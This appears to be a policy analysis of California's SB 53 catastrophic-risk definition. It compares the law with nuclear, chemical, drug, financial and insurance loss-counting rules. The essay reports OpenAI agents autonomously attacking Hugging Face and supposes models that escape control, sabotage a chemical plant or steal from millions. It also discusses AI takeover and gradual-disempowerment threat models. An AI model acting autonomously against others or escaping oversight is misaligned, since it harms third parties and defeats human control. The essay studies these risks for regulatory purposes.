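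These are still proposals. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But a new California law usually takes effect the January after it passes (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), and a faster start normally needs a two-thirds vote. Without that vote, the current definition could remain in force throughout 2027. New York and Illinois are due to start applying the same definition on 1 January.

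### Which risks do companies assess?

A developer's safety framework shows which events the developer tries to anticipate, whereas incident reports cover events that have already happened. Most frameworks cover only a few events.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest at 34%. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. They judged only published commitments, so a company with good private practices but little published detail would score badly.

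Nine of the 12 companies monitored between two and four types of risk. These were usually cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Only Google DeepMind covered all four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern, though a minority of frameworks also cover large-scale unlawful discrimination or child sexual exploitation.

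Most companies did not explain what they had left out. Cohere did, saying it excluded radiological and nuclear risks, and models that act or replicate autonomously, because studies of their likelihood were immature. That was a fair description of the research, but a poor reason to stop looking into these risks. Within a year of the study, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face on their own. None of the 12 companies had committed to a process for finding types of risk that were not already on its list.

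Meta and OpenAI publish criteria for deciding which risks to include. According to Stelling and colleagues, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (AI adds to the danger from existing tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable" (people feel the harm at once or nobody can undo it). Neither company explains why the risks it excluded fail these criteria.

The words "instantaneous or irremediable" can exclude a slow harm that a company believes it can correct. Suppose a medical chatbot gives slightly wrong advice for a year and 200 patients die, one at a time. The developer might call this harm remediable because it can fix the chatbot, but the harm would be irremediable if the developer applied the test to the deaths. SB 53 would also exclude these deaths, but only because they did not come from a single incident.

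Meta's list of outcomes it says it must prevent is wider than its test suggests. It includes widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, which would normally build up across thousands of victims. SB 53 would probably exclude most of the fraud Meta chose to assess, because such fraud is hard to call a single incident and human criminals usually direct it.

Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI had set no limit for loss of control equivalent to its thresholds of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which cover only weapons and cyberterrorism.

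### Did the law shape these choices?

The companies mostly made their choices before Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, and all 12 companies in the study had signed up to commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. The legislature also borrowed from company practice. According to the California Assembly's analysis, a committee amended the bill in July 2025 to require developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols, as several already did.

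xAI may have taken its two figures from SB 53 or from New York's similar bill. The March draft of SB 53 already used the same figures when xAI published its final framework in August 2025, but the match does not prove that they came from either bill.

Since SB 53 passed, some companies have begun keeping separate documents for regulators. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025 alongside its own policy, which Stelling and colleagues considered more comprehensive. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

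Those four categories are the same as those in the EU's Code of Practice, while SB 53 has no equivalent of harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore probably took its list from the Code, or wrote one document to satisfy both sets of rules. Regulation seems to have added to the risks that OpenAI formally promises to assess, since its older Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control under that name. There is no sign that OpenAI dropped a risk because it fell below the 50-casualty threshold.

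The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged in September that OpenAI had not published the promised tiers for any major model it had released since May, including GPT-6 Astra. The unpublished tiers would include the one for loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face breach had made most urgent. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, and pointed to the evaluations it publishes under its older framework. If the allegation is correct, the problem is enforcement, and a lower casualty threshold would not solve it.

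### What the public cannot see

In *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before governments commit to stricter policies. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose information about them, and the state checks their claims. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to decide early how officials will sort through it. The Hugging Face breach was the kind of evidence that such a law should collect, and the public learned of it from the two companies involved.

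Much of the evidence the state collects will remain private. Large developers send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, but only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and the public cannot obtain them under California's public records law. OpenAI's summaries from before July might show whether it had recognised that its own hacking tests could endanger other companies. SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature and the federal government, but that clause does not mention the internal-use summaries, which may be the best source on how developers apply the definition of catastrophic risk.

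Independent auditors could fill some of this gap, but the legislature removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, according to the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis. Two laws that Newsom signed in 2026 set up a system for certifying and registering auditors but, as Moses notes, neither requires a developer to hire one.

From 1 January 2027 the emergency services office must produce a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report will be anonymous and aggregated, and will omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A low total could mean that few serious incidents occurred, that most fell outside the four categories, or that developers did not report them. The Hugging Face breach will presumably not appear, because the office decided it did not qualify. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan,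 who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", and the report will not resolve this because it will count only the incidents that developers chose to report.

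## Which harms does a single-incident cutoff miss?

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it. A law built around large single incidents can fail to cover near misses like this one, as well as harm that many people suffer separately, harm that takes years to appear, small losses with a common cause, and losses that nobody can measure in casualties or dollars.

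Some of these gaps are deliberate. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, SB 53's coverage thresholds reflect a wish to regulate only systems that pose risks to society as a whole. Leaving out a harm is reasonable if another law deals with it adequately, but it is a defect if the law can't serve its purpose without the missing information, or if the harm is as serious as those covered and nobody else is responsible for addressing it.

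### Three Mile Island

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission called the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island the most serious to date at a licensed American facility. It still did not qualify as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a legal category that requires an accident to pass two tests and frees claimants from having to prove negligence.

eCFR's *Criterion I* sets out the release test. It is enough for one person outside the plant to face a dose above 20 rem to the whole body, 30 to the thyroid or 60 to the skin. Heavy contamination of 100 square metres of land also qualifies. An accident can pass the damage test, in eCFR's *Criterion II* (1968), through a $2.5 million loss to one person as well as through the five casualties or $5 million in total losses described earlier.

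The Three Mile Island accident released too little radiation to meet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's release test. Even the staff's upper-bound estimate from radiation measurements was only one-fourteenth of the whole-body limit. The Commission counted releases from 28 March to 9 May as one event and ruled that any later release above its normal limits, for example during the clean-up, would be a separate incident. A plant that leaked moderately several times could therefore fall short of the test each time. The Commission also recognised that a worse accident inside a plant could force a widespread evacuation and still release too little radiation to qualify.

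Two campaign groups petitioned for new criteria in July 1979 on behalf of five local residents. In 1985 the Commission proposed three options, two of which would have cut the whole-body limit from 20 rem to 5 and measured damage partly by the number of people evacuated or out of work. Most commenters who took a position wanted to keep the old rule. One commenter warned that lower limits would make an extraordinary occurrence seem less serious, and another that they would raise insurance premiums. Travers (2000), in *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, also recommended keeping the old rule, arguing that 5 rem was close to the dose that nuclear workers could legally receive. The Commission accepted his recommendation and rejected the petition 21 years after the groups filed it (Public Citizen, *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was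 Extraordinary*, 2000).

Residents could still seek compensation. By April 1980, most of those who had lost money in the evacuation had received it. More than 2,000 people later sued over illnesses, and a federal judge ruled against them in 1996 for lack of evidence that radiation was the cause. Even if the accident had been found extraordinary, they would still have had to prove the cause. The threshold was therefore defensible as a limit on a special liability regime, but it would have been a poor way to decide which accidents to learn from.

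### Near misses

The small radioactive releases at Three Mile Island had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to a summary reposted by The Black Vault, an archive of government documents. Yet the accident led to sweeping changes in operator training, emergency planning and control room design, and the regulator tightened its supervision.

The nuclear industry could have learned some of the same lessons from an earlier near miss. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the fault in about 20 minutes, before it did any damage. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could be dangerous. The company had not passed the warning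 on to other plants by March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and the operators there made the same mistake.

Omitting near misses is a defect in SB 53's reporting categories, not in its 50-person figure. Near misses give evidence about the catastrophes the law addresses, and no other state office has the job of collecting it. A narrow definition stops trivial reports from swamping a small office, which is a good argument in an industry with millions of workplaces but a weaker one here, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Like Arnold and Llerena, the advocacy group ARI wants an agency to have the power to adjust which incidents developers must report.

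### Deaths among separate users

In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. The same day, the company described improvements it hoped to make, including easier access to emergency services (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). Seven more lawsuits followed in November, and four of the people they concerned had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative. Courts have not yet decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

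In San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge grouped 12 cases for efficiency. The plaintiffs' lawyers had argued that the cases involved the same defendants and the same version of the same product, and OpenAI supported grouping them. By December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Not all of them concern deaths. For example, two of the three suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October were for people who say ChatGPT made them psychotic and who are now recovering.

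If the allegations are true, these cases resemble System C, the hypothetical product that killed 200 people one at a time, because the deaths share a cause but each is a separate incident. SB 53 would not cover them even without its single-incident rule. Even if all 33 cases involved a death or serious injury, the total would be below the threshold. The plaintiffs in the November suits also allege assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter, which are not among the crimes that SB 53 lists.

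How an incident causes harm can matter more than the number of victims. In September 2026, people who were present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and its chief executive, accusing the company's leaders of putting its public image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The shooting was a single incident, but SB 53's definition would exclude it whatever the number of victims, because a person carried it out with ordinary weapons.

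Other laws do cover chatbot harms. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida had already sued the company and that the chatbot developer Character.AI had settled claims against it. Courts had also refused to protect chatbots under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

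These laws may prove inadequate. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability, and a lawsuit normally begins only after someone has been hurt. Still, courts and consumer protection officials are better equipped than an emergency services office to examine individual conversations. Leaving these deaths out of SB 53 therefore seems reasonable, provided that the other laws work.

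Statistics would not show whether the chatbot caused deaths. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite 67.7 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States in August 2025. At the national suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000, roughly 9,500 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the risk by 1%, there would be about 95 more deaths. That is nearly twice SB 53's casualty threshold but about the same as normal random variation from year to year (the square root of 9,500 is 97). The conversations are better evidence, though people could still disagree about what else was happening in a person's life.

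### Harm that appears later

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on a lawsuit over the death of a woman with epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to stop taking the medication that was keeping her alive. People normally reduce such drugs in stages, so bad advice could cause harm well after the conversation. A court would have to decide whether the incident was the advice, the missed medication or the death.

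Cancer can take decades to appear, as researchers found after the Seveso release. Suppose a model that has escaped its developer's control disables the filters at a chemical plant and exposes 10,000 people to a carcinogen. About 2,000 of them would have died of cancer anyway, and the exposure causes another 60 deaths over 30 years. Those 60 deaths come from one incident and exceed SB 53's threshold, but doctors could not tell which deaths the exposure caused. The increase would also be hard to detect in the total, because it is only 3% and chance alone could easily change the total by 40 deaths in either direction.

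Unlike the nuclear rule, SB 53 sets no time limit for deaths. A developer assessing this scenario in advance could estimate the number of cancers from the expected dose, so the required assessment can cover delayed harm better than a count of victims. The gap is in incident reporting, because there may be no known injury to report early on. The legislature probably did not intend this gap. It could specify that expected deaths count, as the EU's definition of a major accident includes delayed danger.

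### Small losses with one cause

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A common estimate puts the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. The update did not involve a frontier model, but Kasirzadeh (2024) points out in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that a bug in one AI model could similarly cause failures in the systems that depend on it.

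A sudden crash like this is fairly easy to describe as a single incident. It is harder to decide what counts as property damage, because much of the cost was lost business and staff time. A fault that corrupted a few customers' records each day for eight months would also have trouble meeting the single-incident rule, even if it did the same total damage.

Fraud made up of many small thefts is a clearer example. Suppose a model acting without human oversight steals $250 from each of 5 million people over a year, for a total of $1.25 billion. SB 53 lists theft by an unsupervised model among its pathways to catastrophic risk, but it would probably exclude this case because each theft looks like a separate incident. The July 2025 draft would have been much more likely to include it because it also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct".

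Bank records could trace the payments, and the developer's logs could connect them to the model, so weak attribution doesn't justify the omission. Existing fraud law is designed mainly to punish people, and this example has no human criminal. The omission is a defect because the total loss exceeds the AI law's own threshold and was caused in a way that law specifically names, but is excluded only because the model took the money in small amounts.

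The 1968 nuclear rule addresses a similar problem in its damage test, which requires $5 million in total losses, but only $1 million if at least 50 people each lose $5,000 or more. The lower threshold evidently reflects a view that a loss shared by many people can be substantial at a smaller total. The losses must still come from one nuclear event.

### Lost rights

Some harms would not reach either threshold no matter how lawmakers defined an incident. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials demanded that families repay large sums, and some parents lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

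Adding up the repayments would leave out much of what was wrong. The state had treated people as suspects because of their nationality, and they had struggled to get a fair hearing. A threshold for this harm would need a unit such as the number of people denied a right, and legislators would have to decide how many unfair accusations are as bad as one death.

SB 53 leaves such cases to discrimination, privacy and administrative law, with good reason. The Dutch data protection authority did fine the tax authority, though only years after the first families complained. A safety law can include fundamental rights in its reporting rules, as the EU's AI Act does, but the Act sets no casualty figure for them.

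### Catastrophes without a single event

Some researchers argue that slow harm could also become an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord expressly excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum" from what he calls a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh thinks this exclusion leaves out an important possibility.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor.

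Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust in public information, surveillance has discouraged dissent, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

SB 53 could cover the cyberattack if a model carried it out without human oversight, but not the years of damage that made it impossible to recover from. A developer that assessed the attack alone might reasonably expect a terrible but temporary disaster. An incident's severity depends partly on the condition of the society it hits, which no single company can assess well.

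Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that needs no triggering event. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Workers spend their wages, so companies produce what people want. States need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have some reason to listen to citizens. If AI does most of the work more cheaply, these incentives weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens' support less, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of more automation.

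In the milder version, people stay fairly rich but lose influence over how the economy develops. In the severe version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems put those resources to more profitable use. Kulveit and colleagues warn that economic growth could hide the change. A regulator might see no casualties or property damage during the milder version. By the time people began to die, humans might no longer have the power to reverse the change.

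Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both papers treat society as too passive, with feedback that only makes the danger worse. Historically, people have also resisted new technologies, fought over them and changed how they were used. Voters who lose their jobs might demand restrictions on AI long before they lose the power to impose them. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this, arguing that companies and states that hold back will lose out to those that don't. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt that events would follow either scenario closely, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. He also expects that major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI.

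Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh replies that regulators should monitor them the way financial regulators watch for risks building up across the banking system. That is a sensible research programme, but it is not yet a legal test, because she leaves open how to set the critical thresholds and which warning signs to look for.

If the argument is right, gradual disempowerment is the most serious omission, because it would be as bad as any catastrophe SB 53 covers and no existing law is designed to prevent it. But adding it to SB 53's definition would achieve little. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. It suggests managing much of the risk by shaping how society adopts AI and meeting people's economic needs.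 A developer has no control over either, however well it assesses its own model. Kasirzadeh likewise recommends a network of bodies to monitor accumulating harm and central control for decisive risks. SB 53 can reasonably focus on sudden disasters, but legislators should not treat its definition as a complete list of the ways AI could be catastrophic.

### Fifty-one casualties and a billion

SB 53 does not distinguish by size among risks that pass its threshold. An attack that seriously injures 51 people is in the same class as a pandemic that kills a billion. The maximum penalty for both is $1 million per violation, according to Brookings.

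A single class is adequate for deciding whether a developer must consider a risk, but less helpful for deciding how much effort each risk deserves. A company could study a moderately harmful cyberattack in detail, say little about an engineered pandemic, and still have a framework that looks thorough. Companies may set their own tiers, but the Act does not require them to state how large a disaster they have considered.

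Having only one category also makes the threshold harder to lower. The commenter's fear that an extraordinary nuclear occurrence would come to seem less serious was reasonable, because that law has only one special category. With two categories, lawmakers could require a brief assessment of accidents with ten casualties and a much more demanding one of disasters with thousands, without treating them as equally serious.

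## Should harm be added up across incidents?

SB 53's single-incident rule would probably exclude the earlier example of a model that steals $250 from each of 5 million people. An aggregate criterion would add up the losses before comparing them with the $1 billion threshold. The EU has a similar rule for IT failures at financial firms, and drug regulators have reviewed accumulated reports of side effects since the 1990s.

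Adding up harm across incidents could count deaths that the product didn't cause, a problem that a single-incident rule mostly avoids. When a billion people use a product, thousands of them will die soon after using it even if it is perfectly safe.

### What an aggregate criterion has to specify

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the EU's rule for financial firms. Incidents too small to report individually count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must check for such patterns every month, and the smallest firms are exempt. The Commission reasons that repeated small failures can point to serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. A similar rule for cloud providers, data centres and online platforms, reproduced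 by Springlex (2024), adds up only financial losses.

Suppose SB 53 had a clause like this. The thefts would qualify, because they share a root cause and far more than two occur within six months. But if only six months of losses count, the total would be $625 million and the law still wouldn't apply. If older thefts count too, the total would pass $1 billion after about ten months. The Commission's wording does not make clear how far back the total goes, so a legislature that borrowed it would need to specify this.

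Lawmakers also have to choose which harms count toward one total. If they count by model, a developer can restart the count by releasing a new version. If they count by developer, they combine unrelated harms, and a company with many products will reach the threshold sooner than a more careless company with one. Counting by common cause fits the purpose best, but someone has to investigate to find out which incidents share a cause. The word "apparent" in the Commission's rule helps because it lets a firm act on its first diagnosis.

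A legislature could combine casualties and damage into one total with a summation rule like Seveso III's, using the ratio of $20 million per casualty that SB 53's thresholds imply. The ratio would matter much more in a criterion that adds up harm across incidents than it does now, because small losses are so common. If 40,000 people each lost $500, their losses would count as much as one death. Keeping separate totals for deaths, injuries and money would avoid this.

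A rule for adding up harm across incidents must state what evidence is needed to link a case to the product. Medicine regulators accept a suspected link for some purposes, while courts usually require proof that the product caused the harm.

### Medicines

A company that sells a medicine in the EU has to review the medicine's safety periodically, even if nothing dramatic has happened. Before 2012, according to *Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports*, reviews were due every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. Regulators now set the frequency for each active substance.

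Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013), a company counts suspected side effects both since its last report and since the medicine first went on sale, and groups them by the part of the body affected. It also estimates how many patients took the medicine or, if it can't, the number of patient-days or prescriptions. Without such an estimate, readers couldn't tell whether 500 reports of liver damage were alarming or trivial.

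According to the European Medicines Agency's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*, regulators assess medicines with the same active substance together, even if different companies sell them under different names. The equivalent for AI would be to combine cases from every app built on the same model, which no single app company could do.

Under the guideline, companies must also send urgent safety information through other channels, and the periodic report is not supposed to be how anyone first detects a problem. *The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports in the safety management* (Ebbers, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2012) found potential safety concerns in 57 of 70 reports on biological medicines in the EU. Regulators may already have known about many of those concerns, so the figure does not show how many were first detected through the reports.

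An AI developer could estimate usage better than a drug company can, since it has logs of every conversation. But it would know much less about the harm, because doctors treating a poisoned patient often ask about medicines and seldom about chatbots.

### The EPA's five-year accident history

The EPA's chemical accident rule is simpler. A company must list its accidents, but they aren't added up, and no total triggers a further duty. According to the text on FindLaw, the list must include every release from a covered process in the past five years that caused deaths, injuries or significant property damage on site. It must also include releases known to have harmed or displaced people, or damaged property or the environment, off site. The company gives the date, duration and chemicals for each release and must submit the list with its risk management plan, according to eCFR's *Five-year accident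 history*.

EPA counts accidents by plant, so a company that buys a plant must include accidents from before the sale in the plant's five-year accident history, according to *Are releases under prior ownership included in the five-year accident history?* Counting AI incidents by model is a good idea too, since a developer could otherwise get rid of a bad record by selling the model.

The list leaves out accidents that the rule doesn't cover. EPA's *Accidental releases from non-covered processes* tells companies to omit releases from processes that hold less than the threshold quantity of a listed chemical. The ammonium nitrate that killed 15 people at West, Texas, was not on the agency's chemical list, so even that explosion would presumably not have belonged in the plant's accident history.

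### How insurers turn many losses into one

Insurers have argued about how to count losses for much longer than AI legislators have. Many policies apply a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears, to each claim. An aggregation clause determines when several claims count as one.

In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided a case about banks whose consultants had sold people unsuitable private pensions. There were around 22,000 claims, according to Insurance Post's *Mis-selling claim hit by aggregation failure*. CMS's *House of Lords overturn Court of Appeal decision on aggregation* puts their total value at about £125 million, with no single claim above £35,000. The banks' insurance had a deductible of £1 million per claim, so the insurer owed nothing if the claims were separate, but up to £124 million, subject to the policy's limit, if they counted as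 one.

The policy combined claims that resulted from "any single act or omission (or related series of acts or omissions)". The trial judge found a single omission, the banks' failure to train their consultants properly. The Court of Appeal disagreed about the training but thought the sales were a related series, because they were very similar and had a common origin. All five Lords rejected both arguments. Each customer received bad advice from a consultant on a separate occasion, and the advice given to one customer did not cause another customer's loss.

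The result depended on the wording. CMS notes that some policies refer more broadly to an "originating cause", which could well have covered the failure to train. Simmons & Simmons' *Aggregation* compares two later cases of repeated dishonesty by one person. In one, the court combined the claims under "originating cause" wording. In the other, it treated a series of thefts as separate under a clause about related acts.

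System C, with its 200 separate deaths a year, raises the same issue. Each fatal answer from a chatbot would probably be a separate act under the Lords' reasoning, but "originating cause" wording would probably allow the deaths to be added together because the same flawed model caused them all. A legislature that wants to add these deaths together should say so explicitly rather than rely on a word like "related".

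A broad clause can also cause problems, by combining claims that have little to do with each other. The UK Supreme Court's *AIG Europe Limited v Woodman and others* (2017) concerned 214 people who had invested in holiday resorts in Turkey and Morocco and were claiming more than £10 million from the developers' solicitors. The insurer's limit was £3 million per claim, so this time the insurer wanted to combine them. On the facts it had, the court grouped the investors in each resort but would not merge the two groups, which made up to £6 million available. Although the mistakes at the two resorts were strikingly similar, the court required a real connection between the transactions, because otherwise the scope for combining claims would be "almost limitless".

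The two cases also show that the same party can want harm counted separately in one situation and together in another. An AI developer would want harm counted as separate incidents to stay below a casualty threshold. But SB 53 sets its maximum penalty per violation, so a developer that failed to report 40 incidents would want a court to treat them as one incident.

### When does a loss happen?

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, against catastrophes. An hours clause limits the period over which they can count losses as part of one catastrophe. 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024) describes a contract that set this period at 72 to 504 hours for events such as hurricanes and floods, and 168 hours for anything else. The reinsurer paid only for losses above £10 million from each catastrophe. 4 Pump Court is the barristers' chambers that represented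 the reinsurer, which lost a dispute over the contract.

The insurer, Covéa, had covered nurseries that closed because of Covid from 20 March 2020 until July. The reinsurer argued that the nurseries had lost income day by day, so only losses in the first 168 hours counted. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2024, holding that each nursery's loss happened when the closure took effect, so several months of lost income fell within that one-week window.

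The reinsurer had also argued that a pandemic was not a catastrophe because it was not sudden. According to HFW's *Reinsurance "catastrophes" and "hours clauses"*, the trial judge thought a catastrophe did not need to be sudden or happen in a particular place. But it had to be a coherent, identifiable happening, with a rough beginning and end, that made things significantly worse. A flawed model on the market from March to October might meet that description. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy and government, would fit it less easily, since nobody could say when it began.

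An AI law with a yearly total would also need to specify which year a loss belongs to. In the earlier example, a model disabled a chemical plant's filters, and one exposure caused 60 deaths from cancer over 30 years. Counting each death in the year it occurs gives about two a year, never close to the threshold of 50, while counting them all in the year of the exposure gives 60.

### Yearly totals for Systems A, B and C

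An aggregate criterion works very differently for the three invented systems. The table shows the chance that deaths in one period exceed 50, assuming System B has at most one accident a year and years are independent of each other.

| System | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| B: 50% yearly chance of 40 deaths | 0% | 25% | 81% |
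| C: 200 separate deaths a year | 100% | 100% | 100% |

System C passes 50 deaths after about three months. System B never passes 50 in a single year, because its one accident kills 40 people. A cutoff of 30 would include System B in any year with an accident, and a longer counting period would eventually include it too. But lengthening the period without raising the cutoff makes the rule stricter, since 51 deaths in five years is only about ten a year.

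System A's total harm stays at zero until the disaster happens, and by then the failure is obvious without a total. A criterion that adds up past harm therefore can't replace a rule about foreseen harm.

### A billion users

System C looks like an easy case only because the example specifies that the product caused all 200 deaths. In practice, a regulator would see deaths with some link to the product, and most of the links would be coincidences.

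Suppose that a billion people use a chatbot, that 4 in every 1,000 of them die each year, and that 1 in 100 of those who die had asked it in the previous month about something related to the cause of death, such as a symptom or a medicine. These round numbers are illustrative, not measured. They give 4 million deaths a year, of which 40,000 have a link to the chatbot. The background rate is therefore 40 linked deaths per million users a year, and a running total that started at midnight on 1 January would pass 50 before midday that day.

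Suppose the chatbot also causes 200 deaths a year. The total rises to 40,200, an excess rate of 0.2 per million users. Chance alone typically moves a count of 40,000 by about 200 in either direction, so a rise at least this large would happen about one year in six even if the product were harmless. Error in the background estimate is an even bigger problem. If the true share of linked deaths were 1.01 in 100 instead of 1, there would be 400 more deaths, twice as many as the chatbot caused.

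The same 200 deaths are much easier to find in a narrower category. Suppose they all happen because the chatbot wrongly says that two particular drugs are safe to take together. If 400 linked deaths a year would involve that combination anyway, the extra deaths raise the count to 600. Chance normally moves a count of 400 by about 20, so the excess would stand out even if the background estimate were 10% too low.

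A developer could do better still by giving a new version to a randomly chosen half of its users. If the error is in the new version, that half would have about 300 deaths of this kind over a year and the other half about 200, while chance alone would normally produce a difference of about 20. The developer could spot the problem sooner by checking the results every month. Comparing groups also avoids having to decide whether the chatbot caused each death. The European Medicines Agency likewise considers case-by-case judgements of cause less valuable when companies can compare rates between groups. However, the method works only if the victims are users, so it would miss people whom a user had harmed with the chatbot's help.

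Narrow categories produce false alarms. If a regulator checked 1,000 categories and flagged every count more than two standard deviations above average, it would flag about 23 by chance. A high count is a good reason to read the conversations, but it isn't proof of harm.

### Rates and totals

Two hundred excess deaths among a billion users is a tiny risk to each person. A specialist medical chatbot that caused 20 deaths among 100,000 users would be a thousand times more dangerous to use, but it would fall below a cutoff of 50 deaths. Total deaths show which product does the most harm overall, so a death rate is also needed to identify the one most dangerous to its users.

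The European Commission uses both a percentage and a fixed total in its financial rules. One of its tests for a major incident is met if the incident affects more than 10% of the clients who use a service, or more than 100,000 clients. For a bank with 2,000 clients, 201 are enough. At a bank with 10 million, a million clients could be affected without exceeding the percentage limit, so the fixed total applies first. The Commission added the fixed total mainly for larger firms. An AI law could copy this by setting one limit for excess deaths and another for excess deaths per million users.

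### Lives saved, and harm counted twice

If the chatbot caused 200 deaths but prevented 2,000, for example by persuading people with chest pain to call an ambulance, there would be no harm to report under a law that counted net deaths. Counting that way might be right if the only choice were between keeping the product and banning it. But the developer could probably fix the drug error and keep the benefit, so the 200 deaths should still be reported.

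Medicine regulators weigh benefits against risks, and the European Medicines Agency's guideline calls for a fuller discussion of benefits when the risks have changed significantly. A medicine's benefits and side effects mostly go to the same patient, who has agreed to take it. But an AI model can help its users and harm strangers, so subtracting its benefits from its harms is harder to justify. Lives saved are also at least as hard to attribute to a model as lives lost, and the developer has an incentive to overestimate the number saved.

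Double counting is a more practical problem. If a person consulted two chatbots before dying, two developers might report the same death. If a model steals $250 from a customer and the bank refunds it, both the customer and the bank might report the loss, and the thefts at the start of this section would appear to total $2.5 billion. A rule should count each victim and each loss once, which requires a way to match reports. The Commission avoids one version of the problem because its rule for recurring incidents combines only those that were too small to count individually.

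The burden of reporting depends heavily on the format. If every linked death needed its own report, the chatbot with a billion users would require about 110 reports a day, nearly all of them irrelevant. One report every six months, with counts for each kind of harm and an estimate of usage, would be far easier to read, though it would still take the developer substantial work. Drug companies, for example, get 70 days to prepare a report that covers six or twelve months. An EU regulation provides a single reporting template that financial firms can also use for recurring IT failures.

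### The case for one incident at a time

The best argument for SB 53's single-incident rule is that slow harm gives people time to react. A developer can correct System C after the first 20 deaths, if somebody notices them, but has no such chance with System A. It therefore makes sense to reserve the most demanding advance planning for disasters that happen all at once.

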